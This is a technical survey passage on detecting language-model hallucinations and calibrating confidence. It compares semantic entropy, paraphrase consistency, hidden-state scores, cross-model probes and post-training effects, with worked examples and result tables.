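Other versions compare the texts by word similarity or by asking a language model whether they agree. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) uses the NLI version because it did better than those based on text similarity, word frequencies or question answering. *SeSE* (2025) describes the version that prompts a language model as the best. With ten samples and a five-sentence answer, it needs ten calls to generate the samples and fifty to check the sentences against them.

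Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers to a question differ in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues applied it to hallucination in *Nature* in 2024. Their target was confabulations, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) explains as answers that are both arbitrary and incorrect. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
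2. Group those that mean the same. An NLI model puts two answers together if each implies the other, so "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" end up in one group.
3. Add up the probability of the answers in each group $C_k$, rescale so that the groups total 1, and compute the entropy:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{k} P(C_k)\,\log P(C_k).$$

The third step calculates each group's probability from the token probabilities. When the service does not provide token probabilities, the discrete version uses each group's share of the samples instead, so it needs only the generated text.

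Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Using natural logarithms, the discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.90 \text{ nats}.$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A simpler score is the share of the other answers that agree with the one the user received. If that answer is in the largest group, five of the other nine agree with it, so its score is 5/9, or 0.56.

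The two scores measure different things. If the groups had been 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, agreement would still be 5/9, but entropy would rise to 1.23 because the four answers outside the largest group would all differ. If the user had received an answer from the group of three, its agreement would fall to 2/9 while the entropy stayed at 0.90. Entropy measures how much the model's answers to a question vary, so it gives all of them the same score. A user choosing between two answers to the same question also needs agreement.

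Grouping also requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same. Two measures in the comparison by Ou and colleagues instead use the degree of similarity between each pair of answers. Deg is 1 minus the average similarity, and EigV estimates the number of distinct meanings. For the groups of 6, 3 and 1, if answers in the same group have similarity 1 and all others 0, Deg is 0.54 and EigV is 3. When similarities are between 0 and 1, EigV can fall between whole numbers, so two partly overlapping answers count as somewhere between one meaning and two.

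All these scores are based on disagreement among a model's answers, which is taken as a sign of error, so a wrong answer that the model repeats every time gets the best possible score.

### Rephrasing the question

Zhao and colleagues vary the question instead of relying on random variation between repeated samples. In one of their examples, ChatGPT calculated a restaurant's weekly takings as $240 when the owner was called Tom and $108 when he was called Kanan, although the numbers in the problem were the same. The correct answer was $180. Their method checks for this kind of instability and for unusual wording in the question.

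For an open question, the model writes ten paraphrases, and a further prompt filters out any that change the meaning. For multiple-choice questions, the program reorders the options, and for arithmetic problems, it swaps the names of the people. The model then answers each version with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so differences between answers come from the wording rather than random sampling.

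Next, the method checks whether pairs of answers agree. If the answers have a fixed format, a program compares them. Otherwise the model labels each pair "Same" or "Contradicted". The consistency score is the share of the other answers that match the answer to the original question, as in the 5/9 above.

The method forms groups by starting with one randomly chosen answer. It compares each remaining answer with a random member of every existing group, adds it to the first group that matches, and starts a new group if none does. This can take far fewer comparisons than checking every pair, but one mistaken "Same" can put an answer in the wrong group, and the result can depend on which members the program draws. When the researchers checked the grouping by hand on factual questions, its precision was 89% for ChatGPT and 81% for Llama 2.

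The second score is the entropy of the groups. Zhao and colleagues omit the minus sign from its formula, which would make the example's score −0.90 and give higher values to answers that agree more. They describe higher entropy as more randomness, so they meant the usual formula.

The last ingredient is the atypicality of the question $q$, whose tokens are $x_1, \dots, x_T$:

$$A(q) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

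$A(q)$ is high when the model assigns a low probability to the wording of the question. It averaged 228 for questions that Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, got wrong and 204 for those it got right. Part of that gap may come from length, because every extra token adds to the sum and longer questions may also be harder. The method therefore also uses $A(q)$ divided by the number of tokens. Both versions need the probabilities of prompt tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could not compute them for ChatGPT or GPT-4 and used only consistency and entropy for those models.

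#### What Zhao and colleagues found

The table gives PR-AUC for finding ChatGPT's wrong answers. The scores date from 2023, and each is based on 200 test questions. "Sampling agreement" is plain agreement among ten randomly sampled answers to the unchanged question.

| Method | ARC | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | SVAMP | FaVIQ | ComQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.108 | 0.225 | 0.118 | 0.179 | 0.460 | 0.271 |
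| Sampling agreement | 0.142 | 0.260 | 0.527 | 0.305 | 0.571 | 0.318 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.236 | 0.394 | 0.211 | 0.257 | 0.523 | 0.396 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.409 | 0.402 | 0.563 | 0.282 | 0.597 | 0.429 |

The method ranks first on five of the six datasets and loses to sampling agreement on SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems. The results for GPT-4 follow the same pattern. ChatGPT was wrong on only about 10% of the ARC questions, so the method's large lead there depends on where roughly 20 wrong answers fell in the ranking, or about ten for GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues also used an early form of SelfCheckGPT, based on text similarity and token probability, rather than one of the forms that later papers preferred.

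Of the open models, Vicuna gave the better results, with the full method beating every alternative on all six datasets. With Llama 2 it did so on only four. It lost on ComQA and on FaVIQ, where it scored 0.398 and sampling agreement scored 0.592.

It isn't safe to read those open-model figures as success at catching errors. Llama 2 got 67% of the FaVIQ questions wrong, so random scores should get about 0.67, but the reported chance score is 0.314, close to the model's share of right answers. Most of the other columns for Llama 2 and Vicuna show the same reversal. The calculation may have treated right answers as the ones to find, or the paper's table of error rates may be wrong. Comparisons within a column may still hold.

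A second result on FaVIQ is also odd. When Zhao and colleagues combined sampling agreement with atypicality for Llama 2, the score dropped from 0.592 for sampling agreement alone to 0.402. Adding another signal to a strong one should not normally lower the score so much. Either the fitting went wrong or the 0.592 is unreliable, so the result doesn't show that repeated sampling is better than paraphrasing.

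The same experiment is the most direct test of whether paraphrasing helps, because it replaces answers to paraphrases with random samples and keeps atypicality in both versions. Paraphrasing did better on all six datasets for Vicuna but on only two of six for Llama 2. Raising the number of paraphrases from 10 to 20 or 30 helped ChatGPT slightly. On open questions, the method cost twice as much as SelfCheckGPT, at $0.092 against $0.046 per question with GPT-4 at the prices of the time. On multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, where simple rules produce the variants, the costs were about equal.

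#### Other uses of paraphrases

A user who can see token probabilities can combine them with paraphrasing. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does this for multiple-choice questions. For each option $y$, it takes the probability $p_j(y)$ under each of $P$ paraphrases and computes either the average doubt or the worst case:

$$S_{\text{mean}}(y) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\bigl(1 - p_j(y)\bigr), \qquad S_{\text{worst}}(y) = \max_{j}\bigl(1 - p_j(y)\bigr).$$

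If an option has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 under three wordings, the average doubt is 0.3 and the worst case is 0.6. The user needs one model call per wording and doesn't have to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. The paper then uses these scores in conformal prediction, which returns a set of options large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Computing the scores requires no graded answers, but the paper uses them to set the size of that set.

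### Reading hidden states without training

To predict the next token, a language model computes a number called a logit, $w_c^\top z + b_c$, for every token $c$ in its vocabulary. Here $z$ is the model's last hidden vector, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weight vector and bias for token $c$. The token with the highest logit is the most probable one, so the space of hidden vectors can be divided into regions according to which token is most probable. If $z$ lies close to a border between regions, a small change in $z$ could make a different token the most probable.

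Liu and colleagues use that distance to detect errors. Their fDBD score approximates the distance from $z$ to the region of another token $c$, where $\hat{c}$ is the most probable token:

$$\tilde{D}(z, c) = \frac{\bigl|(w_{\hat{c}} - w_c)^\top z + (b_{\hat{c}} - b_c)\bigr|}{\lVert w_{\hat{c}} - w_c \rVert}.$$

The numerator is the difference between two logits, which determines only the ratio of the two token probabilities. A difference of 2 makes one token about 7.4 times as likely as the other. The denominator measures how far apart the two weight vectors are, which the probabilities don't show. A logit difference of 2 gives a distance of 4 if the vectors are 0.5 apart and 2 if they are 1 apart. fDBD rescales these distances by the size of the hidden vector (measured from an estimated centre), then averages them over the alternative tokens and over the whole answer. A simpler score, NCI,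 measures how closely $z$ points towards the weight vector of the chosen token. In a model without the terms $b_c$, such as Llama-3.2-3B, NCI reduces to the top logit divided by the length of $z$.

Both scores need the hidden states and output weights, but only one answer. On Llama-3.2-3B, fDBD reached an AUROC of 0.68 on CommonsenseQA and 0.76 on both GSM8K and AQuA, compared with 0.63, 0.70 and 0.73 for perplexity. Generation slowed from 31.9 to 32.7 milliseconds per token. Semantic entropy did worse, at 0.61, 0.64 and 0.65, but it used only three samples. Liu and colleagues argue that comparing samples works poorly for reasoning because many chains of reasoning can be valid. They also report that the advantage of their scores can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

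*Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (Ding, Hu and Fan, 2026) compares sampled answers by their hidden states instead of their text. The method draws ten answers and takes each token's vector from the model's middle layer, so each answer becomes a cloud of points. The distance between two answers is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud into the other (the Wasserstein distance). AvgWD averages this distance over the 45 pairs of answers. EigenWD converts the distances into similarities and is larger when the answers form several clusters, much as EigV is for text.

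AvgWD had an average AUROC between 0.70 and 0.74 across five open models and four tasks, with the same ten samples used for each method. Its lead over discrete semantic entropy ranged from 0.01 on Qwen3-8B to 0.04 on Qwen3-32B. This gain is modest, and it requires storing hidden vectors and solving 45 transport problems per question. On MATH-500's mathematics problems, discrete semantic entropy did better than AvgWD for two of the five models.

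The method can also work with a hosted model. Ding and colleagues sampled answers from DeepSeek-Chat, fed them to Llama-2-7B, and compared the hidden states that Llama produced for them. EigenWD had an average AUROC of 0.77 over three datasets, compared with 0.64 for discrete semantic entropy. Llama-2-7B is much weaker than DeepSeek-Chat, but it only has to represent the answers in a way that shows how much they differ, which is easier than judging whether they are true.

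### Cost and accuracy compared

The table lists what each method needs beyond the original answer. Where a method compares samples, the count assumes ten new ones.

| Method | What it reads | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, perplexity | Output token probabilities | None |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" | 1 |
| Stated percentage | Text | None, or 1 if asked afterwards |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | 10 samples, then 10 checks per sentence |
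| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities, or text in the discrete version | 10 samples, plus comparisons by an NLI model |
| Zhao and colleagues | Text, and prompt token probabilities for atypicality | 1 to 10 for paraphrases, 10 to check them, 10 answers, at least 10 comparisons |
| fDBD, NCI | Hidden states and output weights | None |
| AvgWD, EigenWD | Hidden states | 10 samples |

No method is best in every comparison. In the overall ranking by Ou and colleagues for answers given without written reasoning, Deg and EigV came first, the plain probability of the answer came second, and methods that ask the model for a judgement came third. But this ranking averages seven measures, including ECE, so the scale of a method's scores can affect its place. Discrimination is more informative for someone who will recalibrate the scores anyway, and ranking by it changes the order. On Qwen3-1.7B's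 answers to TriviaQA, drawing ten samples gave no advantage over using the token probabilities of a single answer. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.710, compared with 0.699 for Deg, EigV and semantic entropy, and 0.650 for P(True) and SelfCheckGPT.

BSDetector, which combines agreement among samples with the model's own judgement of its answer, had the highest of the 16 scores in that test, 0.723. This fits what Xiong and colleagues had found with stated confidence. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) similarly argues for combining agreement with token probabilities, because the two signals fail on different questions. One of its methods uses the signals differently depending on how many distinct meanings the samples contain. A user who already pays for ten samples often gets their token probabilities at no extra charge, so the combination is cheap to try.

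The task can matter more than the method. When Qwen3-1.7B answered GSM8K problems without writing out its reasoning, it got nearly all of them wrong, and most methods ranked its answers no better than chance. Liu and colleagues tested other models on the same benchmark with reasoning, and the methods mostly scored between 0.64 and 0.77. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, the margins of error in Ou's results are about ±0.04, too wide to separate most of the methods.

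### How much "no training" promises

The scores of Zhao and colleagues given above come from the version they fitted with XGBoost. For each dataset, they used 500 questions for training and another 500 for choosing settings, then expanded both sets tenfold with paraphrases. Reproducing those scores on a new subject requires a comparable supply of graded answers.

In their equal-weight version, Zhao and colleagues rescaled each signal to run from 0 to 1 and added the results. They tested it only on the two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, where its PR-AUC was about 0.025 lower than the fitted version's on average and 0.054 lower at most. It still beat all the older methods in the same ten of twelve cases as the fitted version. The rescaling needs a batch of questions to find each signal's range, but not their correct answers, so the method works without graded data.

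Smaller choices can also depend on graded answers. Liu and colleagues get their best fDBD results by limiting the comparison to the $k$ most probable alternative tokens, and they choose $k$ on a graded subset of each dataset. Using the whole vocabulary avoids that choice and lowers AUROC by about 0.01 at most. Ding and colleagues offer two scores, EigenWD and AvgWD. EigenWD did better on Llama models and AvgWD on Qwen models, but they could see this only after grading. AvgWD would still have been a safe choice in advance, since its average beat the best competing method on all five models. Even the prompt for the simple yes-or-no question in Kadotani's experiment included ten worked examples with their correct labels.

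Some methods also depend on training that someone else has done. Semantic entropy groups answers using an NLI model trained on a large collection of sentence pairs, which people labelled for whether one sentence implies the other. The user therefore doesn't have to grade any answers. But the NLI model can misjudge technical text unlike the sentences it was trained on, and semantic entropy will then group answers with different meanings together or separate answers that mean the same thing.

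## Errors that untrained methods miss

Agreement among a model's answers measures how stable they are, which is only a rough guide to whether they are true. If the model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample, agreement will be as high as for a consistently correct answer, and token probability and P(True) can be high too. How serious this is depends on how many wrong answers are stable and whether any other signal detects them.

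### Answers that are wrong every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. For each wrong answer that a model gave with greedy decoding, they drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5 and used an NLI model to compare the answers' meanings. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same, and as inconsistent otherwise.

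Counting an error as consistent only when all 15 samples match is a strict rule. A model that gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.95 produces 15 matching samples only 46% of the time, so some errors in the inconsistent group are nearly as stable as the consistent ones. The number of consistent errors also depends on temperature, because answers vary more at higher temperatures.

Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, inconsistent errors fell sharply, while self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer mistakes, but resampling can reveal a smaller share of them.

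To see which detectors catch self-consistent errors, the researchers built two test sets for each model and dataset. The wrong answers were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones. The table gives AUROC averaged over both datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
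|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy is the best untrained method on inconsistent errors, but it does worse than chance (0.46) on self-consistent ones. Most of this drop comes from how the test set was built. If 15 samples agreed with a wrong answer, ten more will usually agree too, so the wrong answer's entropy is close to 0 and a right answer can hardly have lower entropy. The 0.46 confirms that the method misses self-consistent errors, but it doesn't measure how often a user would encounter them.

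The results for P(True) and the probes are more informative, because neither method measures agreement. The probe is a small neural network that takes the hidden state at the answer's last token as input. Even when it was trained on graded answers from the same dataset, its average AUROC was 0.10 lower on self-consistent errors. Training helps, but a falsehood the model has learned firmly is harder to tell from a fact even in the model's hidden states.

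### Checking with a second model

Different models tend to repeat different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues use this in a cross-model probe. They feed the question and the first model's answer into a second model, called the verifier, and train a separate probe on the verifier's hidden states. The final error score combines the two probes:

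$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{answering model}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}},$$

where graded validation answers determine the weight $\lambda$. The method needs one pass through the verifier and generates no new answers.

The second probe raised AUROC on self-consistent errors by about 0.06 when the training questions came from the same dataset as the test questions, and by 0.08 when they came from the other dataset. A user with a second model and graded answers on a different subject would have done slightly better (AUROC 0.83) than a user with graded answers on the right subject but no second model (0.81).

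Some of this gain may come from the verifier's greater knowledge, since every verifier in the main comparison was larger than the model it checked. A smaller experiment on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ helps to test this by using two weaker 3B verifiers, one Qwen and one Llama. A probe on the answering model's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Probes on the verifiers scored about 0.81 alone, but adding the Qwen verifier to the model's own probe raised the AUROC to 0.836, and adding the Llama verifier instead raised it to 0.845. The weaker models evidently supplied information that the answering model's hidden states lacked.

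Model size mattered more than model family. Llama-3.1-70B raised AUROC to 0.879, and Qwen2.5-72B raised it to 0.869. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best value of $\lambda$ was 1, so the answering model's own hidden states added nothing.

A user without graded answers can still compare the answers of two models. The 9.6% overlap suggests this would expose many errors that resampling misses, but that figure comes from a single pair of models. Models that share training data or learned from each other's output may have more errors in common. Disagreement also doesn't show which model is wrong.

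### Semantic illusion, confabulation and expressed uncertainty

Another way to sort errors is to see whether the model can answer correctly when asked differently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took questions that a model had got wrong and repeated them with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five decoding settings, without adding hints. Each question then got one of three labels:

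- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version of the question produces the correct answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version produces the correct answer, but at least one produces an admission such as "I don't know".
- **Confabulation:** every version produces a wrong answer, stated without reservation.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

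In work on semantic entropy, "confabulation" refers to arbitrary answers that change from one sample to the next. Kim and colleagues use the word for answers that are always wrong, whether or not they change. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Adam Kalai would be a confabulation in both senses if no wording of the question produced the right date or an admission of ignorance, but repeated sampling still exposes the error. A model might instead always answer "Sydney" to one wording of the question about Australia's capital and "Canberra" to another. This is both a self-consistent error and a semantic illusion, and rephrasing the question would reveal it where resampling would not.

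Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When every instruction asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction that allowed the models to reply "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%.

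Most of the confabulations therefore disappeared once the prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer. This instruction is easy to add, and it exposes errors that agreement among forced answers could miss. But the percentages cover only questions the model got wrong, so they don't show how often the instruction would make it withhold a right answer.

#### Which signals find which errors

The next table gives results for seven uncertainty-based detectors. A higher score means the detector rates the answer as more doubtful.

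| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, answer-only instructions | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Errors missed, answer-only instructions | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Average score, "I don't know" allowed | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors missed, "I don't know" allowed | 50% | 36% | 31% |

The detectors differ so much that the gap between 34% and 36% means little. The 50% is based on the 4% of errors that were still confabulations once the model was free to admit ignorance. Users most need to catch these answers, but the test contains few of them.

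Kim and colleagues grouped the detectors by the signal they use. Detectors based on what the model states in words did best on expressed uncertainty and worst on confabulation. Detectors that read internal states did best on confabulation, which fits the results for Tan's probes. Methods based on agreement had their clearest advantage in correcting semantic illusions rather than detecting them.

Paraphrasing a question may not expose a semantic illusion, because the right answer can be rare even though, by definition, some wording or setting produces it. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered 17% of the 30 paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. If the paraphrases were independent, ten of them would produce at least one right answer about 84% of the time for Gemma and 75% for Llama. But the other answers could still repeat the original error, leaving agreement at 0.8 or 0.9, which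 most users would read as high confidence.

#### Detectors that find admissions of ignorance

A detector can score well by flagging replies that are already admissions of ignorance. If a benchmark marks 100 replies wrong and 32 of them are "I don't know", a program that searches for that phrase would catch 32% of the supposed errors with no false alarms, yet find no false statements. Kim and colleagues audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as separate from estimating uncertainty. The problem can be avoided by excluding such replies before scoring a detector, as Terven's group did.

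Kim and colleagues go further and treat high scores for expressed uncertainty as a failure of the detectors. That seems too harsh, because their label applies to the question, not the reply that the detector scored. The detectors received only the original question, which the model may have answered with a confident falsehood, admitting ignorance only under another instruction. A user would want that false answer flagged. Most of the 32% are probably cases like this, since only 2% had the label before the researchers added the instruction that allowed "I don't know".

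### How post-training affects confidence

Zhao and colleagues claim that self-detection becomes less effective as developers train models to be more aligned. They make this claim about both token probabilities and agreement among samples, but they support it with citations and don't test it.

Testing it requires comparing a model before and after post-training. A base model has learned only to predict text. In post-training, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and then train it to favor preferred answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with rewards from a second model trained on people's preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

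#### Why the two kinds of training differ

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer a reason to expect good calibration from base models. Training to predict text penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct text. Say a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. If there is only one alternative, its average penalty is

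$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696.$$

Lowering the model's confidence to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.673. Training should produce this easy improvement, at least when the model can predict its likely answers before it starts writing.

Rewarding a model for right answers pushes it towards giving the same answer every time. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other 40%. A model that gives them 60% and 40% of the time is right in 52% of cases (0.6² + 0.4²), while one that always gives the likelier answer is right in 60%. As training favours the second strategy, the model's confidence, measured by how often its answers agree, approaches 100%, although its accuracy is only 60%.

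#### Before and after

Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. For each question they drew 50 samples, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of the largest group with how often its answer was right. Nearly all the base models, including ones with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered without written reasoning. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the one with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that had also been trained with DPO. More accurate models were not generally better calibrated.

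Written reasoning also worsened calibration, sometimes by making models underconfident. When base models reasoned through GSM8K's arithmetic problems, the most common answer was nearly always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples, so the level of agreement understated how reliable that answer was.

These results concern calibration, which a user can often repair with graded answers, but a score that is the same for every answer is harder to repair. *The Alignment Tax* (Mingyi Liu, 2026) measured how often that happens on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. All ten sampled answers fell into one group for 40% of the questions when compared by shared word pairs, and for 79% when compared by similarity in meaning. On the 40%, agreement gives every answer the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The entropy of the individual tokens reached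 an AUROC of 0.60 on those questions, which is better than chance but still weak.

Post-training made such uniform answers more common, though by very different amounts. For Qwen3-14B, the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group rose from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% in the version trained to follow instructions. In a series of models based on Mistral-7B, the share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. It was only 0.5% for Tulu-3, a Llama-based model with a different training recipe that also included DPO. These figures come from a preprint by one independent researcher. Less variety harms detection when a model repeats its wrong answers, but a model that repeats its right answers more often becomes easier to trust.

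*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that instruction training worsened LLaMA-7B's calibration, especially with Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples. Training on human-written conversations did less harm, as did training only added weights (LoRA). RLHF afterwards caused little further damage. These earlier findings differ from the Mistral results, in which supervised fine-tuning did less harm than DPO. But Zhu and colleagues measured the probability of single tokens, and they used LoRA for the RLHF stage, which may have limited its effect. Calibration also worsened as the model made more training passes over the small instruction set, so the amount and variety of training data probably matter as much as the method.

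Zhao's claim therefore holds for some training recipes and some signals. Preference training can remove the variation between answers that agreement relies on and make a model overconfident, but the extent ranges from negligible to severe. Agreement can still be useful after post-training. Tan and colleagues tested only models trained to follow instructions, and semantic entropy still averaged 0.88 on the models' inconsistent errors.

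#### Recent large models

The direction in which post-training shifts stated confidence varies among the large models of 2026. On *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.1875 that random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, but it tended to give higher confidence ratings to its right answers than to its wrong ones. The Brier score of OpenAI's GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse, 0.121, at high effort.

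GPT-5.6 Sol errs the other way. On the questions in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* whose evidence was easy to find, it rated 123 answers 90 or above, and about 21 of them were wrong.

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was extremely overconfident on open conjectures, but Khaitan and colleagues had it choose the problems itself. It picked those it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, which favours problems whose difficulty it underestimated. The gap between its estimates and its success rate is therefore probably larger than it would be on problems chosen by someone else. None of these tests compares a model with its own base version, so they measure the reliability of the finished products but don't isolate the effect of post-training.

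### A proof about learning from true statements

The evidence so far shows that existing detectors miss stable errors. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines what any detector could learn from correct statements alone.

In one formal setup for hallucination detection, there is a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. One of these sets, $K$, describes the real world, but the detector isn't told which one. The language model is represented by $G$, the set of all statements it can produce, and it hallucinates if $G$ contains any statement outside $K$.

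The detector receives true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. It can check whether a statement belongs to $G$ or to any of the candidate worlds. After each statement it guesses whether the model hallucinates, and it succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on. The setup assumes no prompts, error-free data and unlimited computing power.

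Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector given true statements can tell whether a language model produces false ones exactly when a learner could identify the real world, $K$, from the same statements. If a learner can find $K$, the model's statements can be checked against it. For the other direction, they run the detector on each candidate world as if that world were the language model. True statements eventually rule out any world that lacks one of them, and the detector rules out any world that contains $K$ plus something false. The first candidate to pass both checks is $K$.

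E. Mark Gold studied this identification problem in 1967. Dana Angluin later worked out which collections of worlds allow identification, and few do. To see the difficulty, suppose all possible statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world $n$, only the first $n$ statements are true, and in one further world every statement is true. The language model can produce every statement.

The detector first receives statement 1 over and over. This input is consistent with world 1, where the model hallucinates, so a successful detector must eventually report a hallucination. The input then adds statement 2 and repeats the pair until the detector reports a hallucination again, then adds statement 3, and so on. Every statement eventually appears, so the full sequence is a valid presentation of the world where everything is true and the model never hallucinates. The detector fails in that world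 because it reports hallucinations infinitely often.

The paper is wrong to state that no detector exists for its example, the sets of multiples of each whole number. The smallest multiple of 7 is 7, for instance, so a learner that always guesses the multiples of the smallest number shown so far will eventually find the right set. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

#### What labelled errors change

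The result reverses if the detector receives every possible statement with a label of true or false. The detector checks whether the model can produce any statement labelled false. If the model can, one of those statements will eventually appear, and the detector will report a hallucination from then on. If the model can't, the detector never reports one. In the numbered example, when only the first three statements are true, statement 4 arrives with the label "false", which is enough for the detector to decide. This method works for every countable collection of worlds.

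Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for using labelled errors to train detectors, and for RLHF. The support is limited because their detector decides whether a model ever produces a falsehood, while a user needs to know whether a particular answer is false. Their proof with labels also relies on waiting for the relevant statement to appear on the labelled list, so it doesn't show that a detector trained on 500 graded answers will recognize a new error.

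The impossibility result does not rule out the untrained methods of the previous section either. The theory represents a language model only as the set of statements it can produce, leaving out token probabilities, hidden states and how often each answer appears. It also requires a detector that eventually stops making mistakes, but a score with an AUROC of 0.8 can still be useful.

The reason the detector fails does carry over. A detector given only true statements can't rule out a world in which more statements are true, and examples of errors help it do so. Tan's results are consistent with this, since the probes trained on graded answers beat the untrained methods on self-consistent errors, though the probes also had access to more of the model. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it can tolerate wrong labels like those from Terven's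 grading program.

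## Training a separate calibrator

A user with graded answers can use them both to test a detector and to fit an external calibrator, a separate function or model that turns signals about an answer into a probability that it is correct. The answering model stays unchanged. A calibrator can be as small as one number that shrinks every score or as large as a neural network that reads hidden states.

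### The procedure

1. Put several hundred or several thousand questions to the model. They should resemble the questions users will ask, and the prompt and settings should be the ones planned for real use.
2. Grade each answer as correct or wrong, leaving out admissions of ignorance.
3. Choose the inputs, such as an existing score, several scores, the text or the hidden states.
4. Fit the calibrator on one part of the graded answers.
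5. Measure ECE and AUROC on the rest.

The answers used for fitting and those used for testing have to come from different questions. If paraphrases of one question appear in both sets, the calibrator can score well by memorizing that question.

A classifier with many inputs can itself be miscalibrated, so it often needs a further split of the data for rescaling its output. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, trained a small classifier on half of their fitting data and used the other half to rescale its output. When they skipped the rescaling and trained the classifier on all the fitting data, ECE roughly doubled.

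Small test sets inflate the measured expected calibration error (ECE). With 500 test answers in ten bins of 50, a measured accuracy near 0.8 has a standard error of 0.057 in each bin. Even a perfectly calibrated score would show an ECE of about 0.045, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between calibrators mean little on a test set of that size.

### Rescaling a score

The simplest calibrators turn one score into another. They usually work on the log-odds of a score $s$, which are $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. The sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts log-odds back into a probability.

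#### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number $T$:

$$s' = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right).$$

Suppose $T$ is 2.5. A score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by 2.5 gives 1.18, which the sigmoid turns into 0.76. A score of 0.90 becomes 0.71 in the same way. Both scores move towards 0.5, but their order stays the same.

The user picks the $T$ that minimizes the log loss on the graded answers, where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

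$$L(T) = -\sum_i \bigl[y_i \ln s'_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-s'_i)\bigr].$$

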